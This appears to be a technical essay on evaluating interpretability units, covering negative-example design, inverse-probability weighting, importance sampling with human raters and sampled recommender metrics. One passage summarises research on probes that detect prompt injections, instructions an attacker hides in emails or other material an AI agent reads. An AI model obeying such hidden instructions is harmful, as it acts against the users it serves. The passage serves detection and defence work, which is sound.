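To measure recall, a researcher needs positives that were collected without looking at when the unit fires. A probing dataset can supply them if its positives are a random sample, even if it has few negatives. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) notes that most earlier tests of this kind start from a written explanation of a latent, then generate matching texts or search for them. In such tests, a latent can score badly because the explanation is wrong, and the paper proposes a method that needs no explanation.

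Labelling the tokens in a natural corpus where the neuron does not fire is much less practical. In the million-token example, 997,800 tokens are neither paper titles nor firings. If a labeller mistook 1% of them for paper titles, this would add 9,978 false positives to the 1,000 real title tokens, and the neuron's measured recall would fall from 0.96 to about 0.09. Cammarata and colleagues similarly gave no precision-recall curve because recall would have depended mostly on cases where their neuron did not fire strongly, and on any labelling errors among those cases.

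## Which negative examples should a probing dataset contain?

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using the example of a search for neurons that represent politicians. Suppose every example in the dataset is a person's name, with politicians as positives and everyone else as negatives. A neuron that fires on all political content, including phrases like "The Democratic Party", would score as well as one that fires only on politicians, because politicians' names are the only political text in the dataset. If the negatives were random tokens instead, a neuron that fires on every person's name would also score well, because very few random tokens name anyone.

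Each group of negatives can rule out one rival interpretation. To show that a neuron represents politicians, a researcher needs names of athletes and singers to rule out "person", and political text that names nobody to rule out "political". Random tokens are a poor substitute for either group.

### How a negative eliminates a hypothesis

A formal version of this principle comes from Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can learn a new visual concept from one positive example and a few negatives. They treat a concept as a set of attributes, and an input contains the concept if it has all of them. Let $V(x)$ be the attributes of an input $x$. Given a positive $x^+$, any non-empty set $h$ of its attributes could be the concept. A negative eliminates every $h$ whose attributes it has in full, so the remaining hypotheses are:

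$$\mathcal{H} = \{\,h \subseteq V(x^+) : h \neq \emptyset,\ h \nsubseteq V(x^-_j) \text{ for every negative } x^-_j\,\}$$

Take "Angela Merkel" as the positive, with the attributes "person" and "political". The concept could be either attribute alone or the two together.

| Negative | Attributes it shares | Hypothesis it eliminates |
|---|---|---|
| "Serena Williams" | person | person |
| "The Democratic Party" | political | political |
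| "because" | none | none |

Only the combination is left, and it still doesn't quite match "politician" because it also fits a journalist who covers politics. Excluding that alternative would take another group of negatives, and researchers can only exclude alternatives they have thought of.

Ogata and colleagues point out that we don't need to narrow the hypotheses down to one, as long as all the surviving ones classify the inputs of interest in the same way. Likewise, if two descriptions of a neuron pick out exactly the same tokens in a corpus, no negative from that corpus can separate them, and claims about that corpus don't depend on which description we choose.

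In a probing dataset, a group of negatives also has to be large enough to affect the score. Suppose a neuron represents the rival feature, so it fires on every positive and every member of the group, and on nothing else. If the group is $g$ times the size of the positive class, the neuron's F1 is:

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{2+g}$$

Imagine a dataset with 1,000 politicians' names as positives and 3,000 random tokens as negatives, 30 of which happen to name other people. Then $g$ is 0.03, and a "person" neuron has an F1 of 0.99 for detecting politicians. With 500 other people's names among the negatives, its F1 would drop to 0.80, and with 1,000, to 0.67.

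### The rules Gurnee and colleagues used

Gurnee and colleagues used different rules to choose negatives for different kinds of feature. The table lists five of these rules and the rivals each seems to exclude or leave open.

| Feature | Negatives | Rival excluded | Rival left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised token | Random tokens | Units that fire on most text | Units that also fire on something rare |
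| Past tense | Other verbs | "verb" | Units that also fire on words other than verbs |
| Numerator of a fraction | Half from denominators, half random | "inside a fraction" | Units that also fire on something rare outside fractions |
| Politician's surname | Surnames of people in five other occupations | "person" | "political" |
| "social security" | Passages containing only one of the two words in that position | Either word alone | Units that also fire on unrelated phrases |

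The politician dataset has the first weakness because it contains only names. The fraction rule is the best general pattern of the five because it combines a close rival with ordinary text.

The two-word phrases took the most preparation. Gurnee and colleagues started with the thousand most common word pairs and kept those in which neither word predicted the other with a probability of 0.3 or more. From these they hand-picked 21 whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Each passage is 24 tokens long, and the probe uses only the activations on the last token. For "social security", the 4,000 passages that end in "social" and some other word therefore test for neurons that fire on whatever follows "social", and the 4,000 that end in some other word and "security" test for neurons that fire on "security" regardless of the word before it.

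The share of positives in these datasets, which ranges from 11% to 50%, also depends on how they were designed. In many of them, it is one divided by the number of categories. Each of the nine natural languages makes up 11% of its dataset, each of the six occupations 17%, each of the five kinds of athlete 20% and each of the two political parties 50%. Adding a tenth language would lower each language's share to 10% without any change to the network or to French.

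Sometimes a dataset needs more varied positives. Gurnee and colleagues took all of their language data from the European Parliament, and they warn that their probes might respond to a style or topic rather than a language. On this data, a neuron that responds only to French parliamentary speeches would score as well as one that responds to French in general. Adding negatives can't fix this because French text from any other source would be a positive, so the researcher has to collect French text from more sources.

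### Why hard negatives are not enough

A hard negative is an input that lacks the feature but resembles inputs that have it. In Gurnee and colleagues' phrase datasets, every negative is hard because it is a pair of words that shares one word with the phrase. They call the task "easy" because the probe only had to tell the phrase from these pairs. Even neurons that also fire on many unrelated phrases could do this almost perfectly. For three neurons that responded to "social security", some unrelated inputs seem to have caused stronger activations than the phrase itself.

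The formula above helps explain why. Its hypotheses are combinations of attributes that must all be present. A neuron that fires on "social security" *or* "prime factors" isn't such a combination, so it isn't among the hypotheses these negatives can eliminate. Like a dedicated "social security" neuron, it doesn't fire on "social media" or "national security". To distinguish the two neurons, the dataset needs text that contains neither "social" nor "security".

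The model may still represent the phrase even though single neurons fail to distinguish it. The sum of the three neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers had observed.

Random negatives are the obvious source of unrelated text, but the pool they come from also matters. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) labelled the same neurons in a vision model using two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. It labelled one neuron "pool table" using ADE20k and "airplane" using Pascal. The paper scores each label from 0 to 1 by how much the region where the neuron is active overlaps with the labelled object. "Pool table" scored 0.135 on ADE20k but 0.002 on Pascal, while "airplane" scored 0.079 on Pascal and 0.0 on ADE20k. Both matches are weak, but a researcher with only one collection would have had no reason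 to consider the other label.

### Four ways to find hard negatives

**Related labels.** If a corpus already has labels, the simplest way to choose negatives is to take inputs with a related label. *XCOMPS* (2025), a language benchmark covering 521 concepts, distinguishes several kinds of related concept, including those in the same broad category as the positive concept, those that share other properties with it, and those that only tend to appear in similar contexts. For paper titles, these might be section titles, the titles of cited books, and authors' names. Ogata and colleagues use biological classification to adjust how difficult the negatives are. For a newly described species, their negatives range from members of the same phylum to members of the same genus, and closer relatives should rule out more hypotheses. Related labels take little effort to use, but they cover only the distinctions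 that someone has already labelled.

A researcher can also create a negative by making a **minimal edit** to a positive example, changing only the feature. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) treats this as a way to specify the feature itself. For example, a contrast between "she" and "he" in the same sentence defines gender, because nothing else differs. *CE-Bench* (2025) applies a looser version to sparse autoencoders, using 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories that GPT-4.1 wrote about 1,000 subjects. Whole stories can differ in many ways besides the intended one.

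For seven of its 17 concepts, including hedging and causation, *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) makes negatives by removing or replacing the relevant markers in the positive passages. The two passages in each pair may differ in length by at most 25 tokens, so that a probe can't tell them apart by length. For the other ten concepts, such as academic tone, the negatives come from separate sources.

Every method scored an AUC above 0.90 on six concepts, all in the group with independent negatives. The five concepts described as near chance are all in the group with edited negatives. Agarwal attributes the low scores to how the models represent these concepts. That may be right, but the edits also removed differences in topic and vocabulary between positives and negatives, and such differences could have raised the other group's scores. Scoring the same concept against both kinds of negatives would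 separate the two explanations.

**Nearest neighbours.** An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) uses one to choose negatives for scoring written explanations of latents. It joins all the texts on which a latent fires into one string, embeds the string, and looks for the most similar passages on which the latent doesn't fire. The paper calls this "strictly harder" than using random passages. The method needs no labels, but it could work badly for a latent with several meanings, since the passages closest to the combined text may not be close to any one meaning. Embeddings also tend to reflect topic, so for a latent that fires on paper titles, the search could find text from the abstracts but would probably miss the section title "Results".

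The most direct method is to look for inputs on which the unit fires although the feature is absent. A raw-count audit finds them in natural text, but researchers can also create them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) started with latents that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Reasoning text also contains many words like "wait" and "but", so they inserted a few of the tokens that most excited each latent into text with no reasoning in it. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the latents. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them.

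Some methods search for such inputs without first guessing what the unit means. *ContextBench* (2025) tests techniques that modify a text to activate a chosen latent while keeping the text fluent. For some latents, an optimisation procedure found inputs that activated them strongly, whereas GPT-4o went wrong when it worked from top examples and a written description. Artificial inputs prove only that the unit can fire without the feature, not how often it does so in ordinary text.

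### What happens when researchers compare them

If each group of negatives rules out a particular rival explanation of what a probe detects, adding a group to the training data should mainly remove the corresponding errors. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested this in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. The negatives in training data usually come from other points in the same attacked conversations, so a probe can learn where in a conversation attacks tend to come, or how attackers format their text.

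Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of matched negatives. A "clean twin" is the same point in the same task without the injected text. A "look-alike" keeps the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. The table gives the median share of each kind, across six models, that the probes wrongly flagged.

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Usual data | 57% | 96% |
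| With twins added | 22% | 89% |
| With look-alikes added | 37% | 12% |
| With both added | 16% | 9% |

Adding twins to the training negatives did little to stop probes from flagging look-alikes. Adding look-alikes somewhat reduced the flagging of twins, so the groups aren't fully independent. With both added, the share of harmless instructions to people (such as a reminder to bring a laptop) that were flagged fell from 85% to 26%, although none of the probes had trained on this kind of negative.

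These probes combine many activations, so better negatives can teach them to ignore a shortcut, which a single-neuron probe can't do.

In the same paper, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing only position and length, with no access to the model, and it reached an AUC of at least 0.91 on the usual test. This check would suit any probing dataset, because a high score means the negatives differ from the positives in something besides the feature.

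*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) compares random and hard negatives for training an encoder to recognise answers that agree on the facts. The encoder's average AUC was 0.650 with no negatives, 0.705 with random negatives (answers to other questions) and 0.759 with hard negatives (wrong answers to the same question). The paper's explanation is that topic alone is often enough to separate answers to different questions. Neither study compares all four ways of finding hard negatives, and both concern trained classifiers rather than individual neurons, so they support the general principle better than they support any particular method.

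### Mislabelled negatives

The closer a negative is to the feature, the more likely it is to be an unlabelled positive. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) describes this risk in document retrieval, where a "negative" taken from existing text may be a relevant document that nobody labelled. Negatives written by a language model have a different problem, because a classifier may learn to identify them by their style instead of by whether the feature is present.

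With random negatives, the first problem is small for a rare feature. If paper titles make up 0.1% of tokens, 3,000 random tokens would include only about three of them even if nobody had removed the titles. A search for text that looks like a title would find far more. Suppose a share $m$ of a group of hard negatives really has the feature. If the unit has recall $r$ and a true false-positive rate of $f$ on the rest, its apparent false-positive rate is:

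$$f_{\text{apparent}} = mr + (1-m)f$$

Consider a unit with a recall of 0.96 that fires on 0.01% of true negatives. If 5% of the examples labelled negative were really positives, the unit would appear to fire on 4.8% of negatives, about 480 times the true rate.

Automatic labels can easily cause errors on this scale. Gurnee and colleagues labeled each source file with a single programming language, so an HTML page containing JavaScript would count as a negative for JavaScript. Their LaTeX rules label the text inside a pair of braces as positive, but not the braces or the command. A title neuron that starts firing at the opening brace would therefore have a false positive at the start of every title. It is probably best to leave such boundary tokens out of both classes or count them separately.

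Generated examples need checking as well. Ogata and colleagues inspected 1,600 synthetic images by hand and discarded nearly a third, keeping the 1,103 that had the shape, texture and pattern they had asked for.

### Choosing negatives by the unit under test

Several of these methods use the unit's own activations to decide what counts as a negative. The nearest-neighbour method accepts only passages on which the latent doesn't fire. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) pairs images that activate a neuron with similar images that don't, and finds that this leads to more specific descriptions. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), a language model has to pick the one text out of five that doesn't activate a given latent. That text always activates some other latent.

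Using only inputs on which the unit is silent as negatives is reasonable when the aim is to describe the unit or test a description, because the description has to predict when the unit fires. It would be circular in a test of whether the unit represents a given feature, because there could be no false positives and any unit would have a precision of 1.00. For the paper-title neuron, this rule would exclude all section titles because the neuron fires on them.

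Choosing negatives because the unit *does* fire on them creates the opposite bias. The unit's false-positive rate on them is 100% by construction, and its precision depends on how many the researcher includes. Comparisons between units also become unfair, because if the negatives come from neuron A's mistakes, neuron B will look better even if it makes just as many mistakes on other inputs.

Researchers can use a neuron's firings to form a hypothesis, then choose the negatives by label. For example, a researcher who notices section titles among the firings can collect section titles with a text search, whether or not the neuron fires on them. The neuron could fire on anywhere from 0% to 100% of that sample, so measuring the rate tests the hypothesis. The same sample can also be used to test other neurons.

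### A design for the paper-title neuron

Such a dataset for paper titles would have three groups of negatives, or strata: random text, section titles and unexplained firings. The table shows these strata for the constructed million-token corpus, where the neuron fires on all 1,100 section-title tokens.

| Stratum | How the researcher draws it | Tokens | Firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper titles (positives) | Text inside `\title{...}` | 1,000 | 960 |
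| Random text | Random tokens in neither kind of title | 3,000 | 0.3 (expected) |
| Section titles | Random tokens inside `\section{...}` | 500 | 500 |
| Unexplained firings | All firings in neither kind of title | 100 | 100 (by construction) |

The neuron fires on all 500 section titles, so it is not specific to paper titles.

The random stratum checks for common triggers that the researcher hasn't thought of. It will most likely contain no firings. Zero firings in 3,000 tokens puts the rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but at a rate just under that, there could still be roughly 1,000 firings in the remaining text, as many as there are tokens in paper titles. The researcher should therefore report the bound along with the zero.

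The unexplained firings cover part of that gap because they come from the whole corpus. A firing rate for this stratum would be meaningless, so the researcher reads and describes the tokens instead. In this example, they are scattered and show no clear pattern. If 60 of them had been in figure captions, the researcher would add captions as a new stratum and sample it by searching for `\caption{...}` in unused papers.

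Pooling the strata into one score would lose much of the benefit of separating them. With the same paper titles and random text as above, the neuron's F1 would be 0.93 with 100 section-title tokens, 0.78 with 500 and 0.63 with all 1,100, even though its firing rate on section titles is 100% in all three cases.

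## How should sampled examples be weighted to describe the whole corpus?

Pooling the strata gave a different F1 for each number of section titles because every sampled token counted once, however many corpus tokens it stood for. Survey statisticians correct for this by counting each sampled input as $1/q$ inputs, where $q$ is the probability that the sampling scheme includes it. Horvitz and Thompson published the general form of this method in 1952.

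Suppose a researcher wants to know how many inputs in a corpus have some property. Let $y_i$ be 1 if input $i$ has it and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be the sample. The estimated total is:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{q_i}$$

An input with the property adds $1/q_i$ to the estimate $\hat{T}$ if it is sampled, which happens with probability $q_i$, and adds nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average. The average of $\hat{T}$ over many samples is therefore the true total. The probabilities can differ between inputs, as long as the researcher knows them and none is zero.

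In the three-stratum design for the paper-title neuron, the researcher draws 500 of the corpus's 1,100 section-title tokens, so each has a weight of 2.2. The neuron fires on all 500, so they represent 1,100 false positives. The dataset includes all 100 unexplained firings, so each of those has a weight of 1. If one turns up in the random text too, the researcher has to drop the duplicate. The total is 1,200 false positives and the F1 is 0.61, as in the whole corpus. If the researcher drew only 100 section-title tokens, each would have a weight of 11 and the F1 would still be 0.61.

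### Large weights make noisy estimates

In the simpler dataset, each of the 3,000 random negatives represents 333 of the corpus's 999,000 negatives, so each gets a weight of 333. Because these weights are equal, weighting gives the same precision as correcting for the corpus's base rate. Weighting is more flexible, since each group of negatives can have its own weight.

The weights remove the bias from the count of false positives but multiply its random variation by 333. Two false positives occur in about 18% of samples and six in about 8%, so both are ordinary results.

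| False positives in the sample | Weighted count | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 666 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1,332 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 1,998 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| True value | 1,200 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The weighted precision also has a small upward bias, although the count has none. It averages about 0.49 over all possible samples instead of 0.44, because a shortage of false positives raises the ratio more than an equal surplus lowers it.

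Drawing more negatives reduces the error slowly, because the relative standard error of the false-positive count is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of false positives in the sample. To bring it down to 10%, the researcher needs about 100 false positives, and therefore about 83,000 labelled negatives.

### Sampling firings and silent tokens separately

It is much cheaper to use the activations to decide which tokens to label. They split the corpus into $N_1$ firings and $N_0$ silent tokens, and the researcher labels a random sample of each. Let $a$ be the share of the sampled firings that have the feature, and $b$ the share of the sampled silent tokens that have it. The estimated counts are:

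$$TP = N_1 a \qquad FP = N_1(1-a) \qquad FN = N_0 b$$

Precision, recall and F1 follow:

$$\text{precision} = a \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{N_1 a}{N_1 a + N_0 b} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2N_1 a}{N_1 + N_1 a + N_0 b}$$

Precision is now the share of sampled firings that have the feature, as in a raw-count audit, so the calculation involves no large weight. The 300 labels in that audit give a much tighter estimate of precision than 3,000 random negatives can.

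The same approach works with any number of strata. If stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ inputs and the researcher labels $n_h$ of them at random, the estimated total is:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h} \sum_{i=1}^{n_h} y_{hi}$$

The factor $N_h/n_h$ is the weight that the images in the curve-neuron study would need.

Recall is still hard to estimate. The neuron misses 40 paper-title tokens, which are among the 997,840 tokens where it is silent. A random sample of 3,000 silent tokens has about an 89% chance of containing none of the 40, and the estimated recall is then 1.00. If the sample contains one, that token counts as about 333 tokens and the estimate falls to 0.74. The true recall is 0.96, but a sample of this size cannot give any estimate between 0.74 and 1.00.

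One solution is to combine precision estimated from the firings with recall estimated from a probing dataset. If no random sample of positives exists, a simple but unreliable detector can divide the silent tokens into flagged and unflagged groups. Suppose a text search flags 500 silent tokens, including 38 of the 40 positives the feature missed, and the researcher labels all 500 plus a random sample of 3,000 unflagged silent tokens. The estimated recall is 0.96 unless the sample contains one of the other two missed positives. This happens in about one in 166 samples and lowers the estimate to 0.72.

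The best way to divide labels between firings and silent tokens depends on what is being estimated. For precision alone, every label should go to the firings. For the total number of paper-title tokens, each stratum should get labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels, which here puts about 85% of the labels on silent tokens.

### Importance sampling for human raters

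Within a stratum, every input has the same chance of selection. Importance sampling instead sets each input's chance according to how much it is likely to affect the score. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used it to make crowdsourced tests of explanations for neurons in image classifiers affordable. Each explanation was scored by the correlation between the neuron's activations and labels for whether the concept it describes is present in each image. Correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1.

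Computing an exact score requires labeling every image, which costs about $600 for a single neuron and explanation on a dataset of 50,000 images. A uniform sample is cheaper but will often miss the concept. For example, each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes appears in roughly one image in a thousand, so a uniform sample of 180 images contains no example of a given class about 84% of the time.

Let $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{c}_i$ be the activation and the concept label for image $i$, each standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation is the average of $\bar{a}_i\bar{c}_i$ over all images. For a concept that appears in one image per thousand, $\bar{c}_i$ is about 31.6 where the concept is present and −0.03 where it is absent. A few images therefore account for most of the correlation, especially if the neuron fires strongly on them.

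The sampling scheme with the least variance picks each image with probability proportional to $|\bar{a}_i\bar{c}_i|$. Nobody knows $c_i$ before the study, so the researchers substituted predictions from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a piece of text. They then mixed the resulting distribution with a uniform one, $p$:

$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

Each sampled image has a weight of $w_i = p(x_i)/q(x_i)$. This is the inverse-probability weight, scaled so that an image from a uniform sample would have a weight of 1. If the scheme is ten times as likely as uniform sampling to choose an image, that image has a weight of 0.1. The uniform part of the scheme gives every image some chance of selection and keeps $q$ to at least a fifth of $p$, so no weight can exceed 5.

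The weights enter the score more than once. As an earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), explains, the researchers first use them to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the concept labels, because these also depend on how common the concept is. They then standardise the labels and calculate:

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} w_i\,\bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i$$

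Without the weights in the first step, the concept would look as common in the dataset as it is in the sample. The researchers call the weighted result an unbiased estimate. Each weighted average is unbiased when the mean and standard deviation are known, but dividing by an estimated standard deviation leaves some bias in small samples, as with the weighted precision above.

#### Combining unreliable ratings

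*Beyond Top Activations* estimates that human raters err about 23% of the time. If three people rate every image and err independently, their majority vote is wrong about 13% of the time. For a concept present in 50 of 50,000 images, that would produce about 6,700 false positives and 43 true positives.

The researchers instead label each image with the probability that the concept is present given the ratings, which they calculate using Bayes' rule. The calculation starts from a prior, the probability before anyone has rated the image. The table shows the results for three raters, an error rate of 23% and the paper's flat prior of 0.05.

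| Raters who see the concept | Majority vote | Bayesian label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.001 |

Two votes out of three are weak evidence that an image contains a rare concept, because the image is more likely to lack the concept and get two mistaken votes than to contain it. This calculation assumes that every rater has the same error rate on every image, which is unlikely because some images are harder than others. But a version that let the error rate vary between images did slightly worse.

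The prior can also come from SigLIP's prediction for the particular image. This was more accurate in the paper's tests, but it makes the score less independent of SigLIP. In the main study, Linear Explanations, a method that had learned from SigLIP's labels, produced the best explanations. With the SigLIP prior, its average correlation on one of the two networks was 0.25, against 0.16 for the runner-up. With the flat prior, the figures were 0.10 and 0.09. The method may still be better, but the size of its lead on that network depends heavily on the choice of prior.

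#### How much labelling this saves

The 2025 version reported that importance sampling matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about 30 times fewer images, based on a test with real raters on five neurons. The 2026 version used ten neurons and twice as many images per neuron, and lowered the estimate to about 13 times fewer images. Bayesian labels also cut the number of ratings per image to about a third, so the two methods together reduced the total number of ratings about 40-fold. The main study covered 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs for $2,160, compared with an estimated $90,000 without these methods. Its estimates were still rough, with an expected average error of 20% to 25% of the true correlation when using 180 images per neuron and three raters per image.

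The saving also depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. In a simulation with 180 correctly labelled images per neuron, importance sampling reduced the average error from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly. For concepts it could hardly detect, the error stayed at 27%. Poor recognition wastes labels but doesn't bias the weighted averages, because the weights correct for whatever $q$ the researchers used.

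Language-model researchers may not have a detector for their feature that takes little compute to run. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried sampling images based only on the square of the neuron's standardised activation. This worked less well than using SigLIP but much better than uniform sampling. It resembles the split into firings and silent tokens, except that the sampling probability changes gradually with activation instead of jumping at a threshold.

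### Precision at a reference base rate

Weights can describe a corpus other than the one that supplied the sample, which is useful for comparing precision across datasets with different shares of positives. Suppose two units each have a recall of 0.90 and fire on 5% of negatives. If the first is tested on a dataset where 11% of inputs are positives, as for each language in Gurnee and colleagues' collection, its precision is 0.69. If the second is tested on a dataset that is half positives, like the one for political parties, its precision is 0.95. A researcher who compared the two figures directly would wrongly think that the second unit was more selective.

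To remove the difference, the researcher picks one reference base rate $p_0$ and recalculates every unit's precision at that rate. At a reference rate of 1%, this unit has a precision of 0.15 on both datasets. Siblini's calibrated precision uses the same adjustment.

The best reference rate for describing a unit's behaviour in a corpus is the feature's base rate there, but often nobody knows it. In that case the researcher can report precision over a range of plausible rates. The calculation is easier in terms of odds, the ratio of true positives to false positives. For a unit with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$:

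$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{r}{f} \times \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Making a rare feature ten times rarer divides these odds by about ten. The paper-title neuron has an $r/f$ of about 800, so if paper titles make up between 0.05% and 0.5% of a new corpus, its precision there is between 0.29 and 0.80.

That range assumes the false-positive rate is known exactly. If it were estimated from four false positives among 3,000 negatives, its 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.04% to 0.34%. Allowing for both sources of uncertainty widens the range for precision to 0.12–0.93, so the dataset is almost useless for estimating precision in the new corpus.

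Adjusting the base rate for a new corpus also assumes that both corpora have the same mix of negatives. In a collection of short news stories with no section titles, the neuron's false-positive rate would fall from 0.12% to about 0.01%. The researcher would need to weight section titles and other text separately, which requires knowing how common each is in the new corpus.

### Groups that the sample could never include

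Weighting cannot correct for a group that had no chance of being selected, because $1/q$ is undefined and the group adds nothing to the total. In the "prime factors" dataset, for example, weighting the negatives could not account for the neuron's firings on phrases like "International Coven".

A group can also be missing by chance. Suppose a neuron fires on ten figure captions among the 999,000 negatives. A random sample of 3,000 has about a 3% chance of including one, which would count as 333. The estimator is correct on average because a large overestimate in a few samples balances a small underestimate in the rest. But a researcher has only one sample, and it will probably contain none of the ten captions. The usual standard error doesn't reflect this risk either, because it is calculated from the variation within the sample and is zero if the sample contains no false positives.

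Some hard negatives can't be weighted by inverse selection probability because they have no known selection probability. These include sentences that a language model generated to fool a probe and examples that a researcher remembered seeing. Results on these negatives belong in a separate row, outside the corpus-wide estimate. Negatives found by a search are easier to include if the search covers the whole corpus, because the researcher can count the matches, treat them as a stratum and sample from them at random.

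### When sampled negatives reverse a ranking

Researchers often use probing datasets to choose the best unit for a feature, so they may care more about the order of the scores than their values. Sampling can change the order too. Suppose a second neuron fires on 900 of the 1,000 paper-title tokens and on nothing else. Its F1 is 0.95 in both the corpus and the probing dataset. The first neuron's F1 is 0.61 in the corpus but 0.98 in the dataset, so a search of the dataset would choose the first neuron even though the second is better in the corpus. Weighting the negatives corrects the order in about 36 of 37 sampled datasets, because a single sampled false positive lowers the first neuron's weighted F1 to 0.84.

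The same problem arises in recommender systems, which rank a catalogue of items for each user. To test one, researchers hide an item the user liked and see how highly the system ranks it. Ranking a whole catalogue is slow, so many papers rank the hidden item against only a hundred or so random others. *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (Krichene and Rendle, 2020) showed that this can rank a worse system above a better one, even when the results are averaged over unlimited repetitions.

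The example has three systems, five test users and 10,000 items. The score is average precision, which is one divided by the hidden item's rank when there is only one hidden item. The last column comes from 1,000 repetitions with 99 random items.

| System | Rank of the hidden item for each user | Exact score | Sampled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0.010 | 0.336 |
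| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.101 | 0.325 |

System C is ten times better than the others on the exact score and comes last on the sampled one. The reason is that a small sample can't distinguish a good rank from an excellent one. If the hidden item's true rank among $n$ items is $r$, each random item has a probability of $(r-1)/(n-1)$ of ranking above it. With $m$ random items, the sampled rank $\tilde{r}$ follows a binomial distribution:

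$$\tilde{r} = 1 + \text{Binomial}\left(m, \frac{r-1}{n-1}\right)$$

An item at rank 100 has 99 items above it. About 37% of samples include none of them, so the item comes first in those samples. An item at rank 2 comes first in about 99% of samples. The exact scores for these two ranks are 0.01 and 0.5, but their average sampled scores are roughly 0.6 and 1.0. System A gains the most because all of its ranks are good enough to benefit from sampling.

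The order also changes with the sample size. With fewer than 50 random items, the order is A, C, B. With about 200 it is A, B, C, and with about 500 it is C, A, B. *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling* (Rendle, 2019) gives the same example and adds that another common score, whether the hidden item is in the top ten, needs about 5,000 of the 10,000 items to be reliable. Krichene and Rendle also report an experiment on real film ratings in which a researcher using the sampled scores would have picked the worst system as the best. The scores varied little between repetitions, so repeating the test would only have made the researcher more confident in the wrong answer.

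#### The correction and the replies

Krichene and Rendle advise against sampling where it is avoidable, and offer two corrections where it isn't. The simpler one estimates the true rank before calculating the score:

$$\hat{r} = 1 + \frac{(n-1)(\tilde{r}-1)}{m}$$

Under inverse-probability weighting, if 99 items are sampled at random from 9,999, each sampled item that ranks above the hidden one counts as 101 items. The estimated rank is right on average, but the score can still be wrong because average precision is not a linear function of rank. In the three-system example, the formula gives average scores of about 0.38 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.22 for C, which is the wrong order. An item that comes first in the sample still gets an estimated rank of 1, whether its true rank is 2 or 100. In the experiment on film ratings, however, the corrected scores gave the true order more often than the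 uncorrected scores did.

Their other correction replaces the score with a new function $\hat{M}$ of the sampled rank. It chooses the function that minimises the squared bias plus a multiple $\gamma$ of the variance, summed over all possible true ranks:

$$\sum_{r=1}^{n}\left(\left(E[\hat{M}(\tilde{r})\mid r]-M(r)\right)^2 + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat{M}(\tilde{r})\mid r]\right)$$

Here $M(r)$ is the exact score. This gave better results than rescaling the rank, but someone has to choose $\gamma$ carefully.

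Later work mostly accepts the diagnosis and tries to improve the correction. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) objects that choosing $\gamma$ is ad hoc, and derives an estimator by minimising the expected error directly. A related dissertation, *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2024), explains that the variance gets less weight in that estimator as the number of test users grows. To address the blind spot at the top of the ranking, the dissertation proposes drawing more random items for users whose hidden item comes first in the initial sample, because a small sample reveals least about the true rank in those cases.

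Pellegrini, Zhao and Murray (2022), in *Don't Recommend the Obvious*, dispute the assumption that a sampled score should always approximate the exact one. They defend sampling negatives by popularity because the score then measures whether a system can distinguish a user's particular tastes from what most people like. Similarly, a probing score that uses only section titles as negatives can be useful for testing whether a neuron distinguishes paper titles from other headings. This score needs no weights as long as nobody presents it as the neuron's precision in ordinary text.

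## Which metrics still work when features are rare?

A good score should fall when someone replaces the right label for a unit with a worse one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen and colleagues) turns this requirement into two tests and applies them to 18 scores for comparing a unit with a feature.

The Missing Labels Test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow, like "dog" for the pet neuron. The Extra Labels Test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad, like "animal". The researchers rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and measured the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passes if that share is above 90% on both tests, for both real and simulated units.

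The real units came from eight setups using various vision and language models and four datasets. In six setups, the units had a known function, such as predicting one image class or one token. The simulated units fired on every input with the feature and on no others, and the feature's base rate ranged from 49.9% down to 0.01%.

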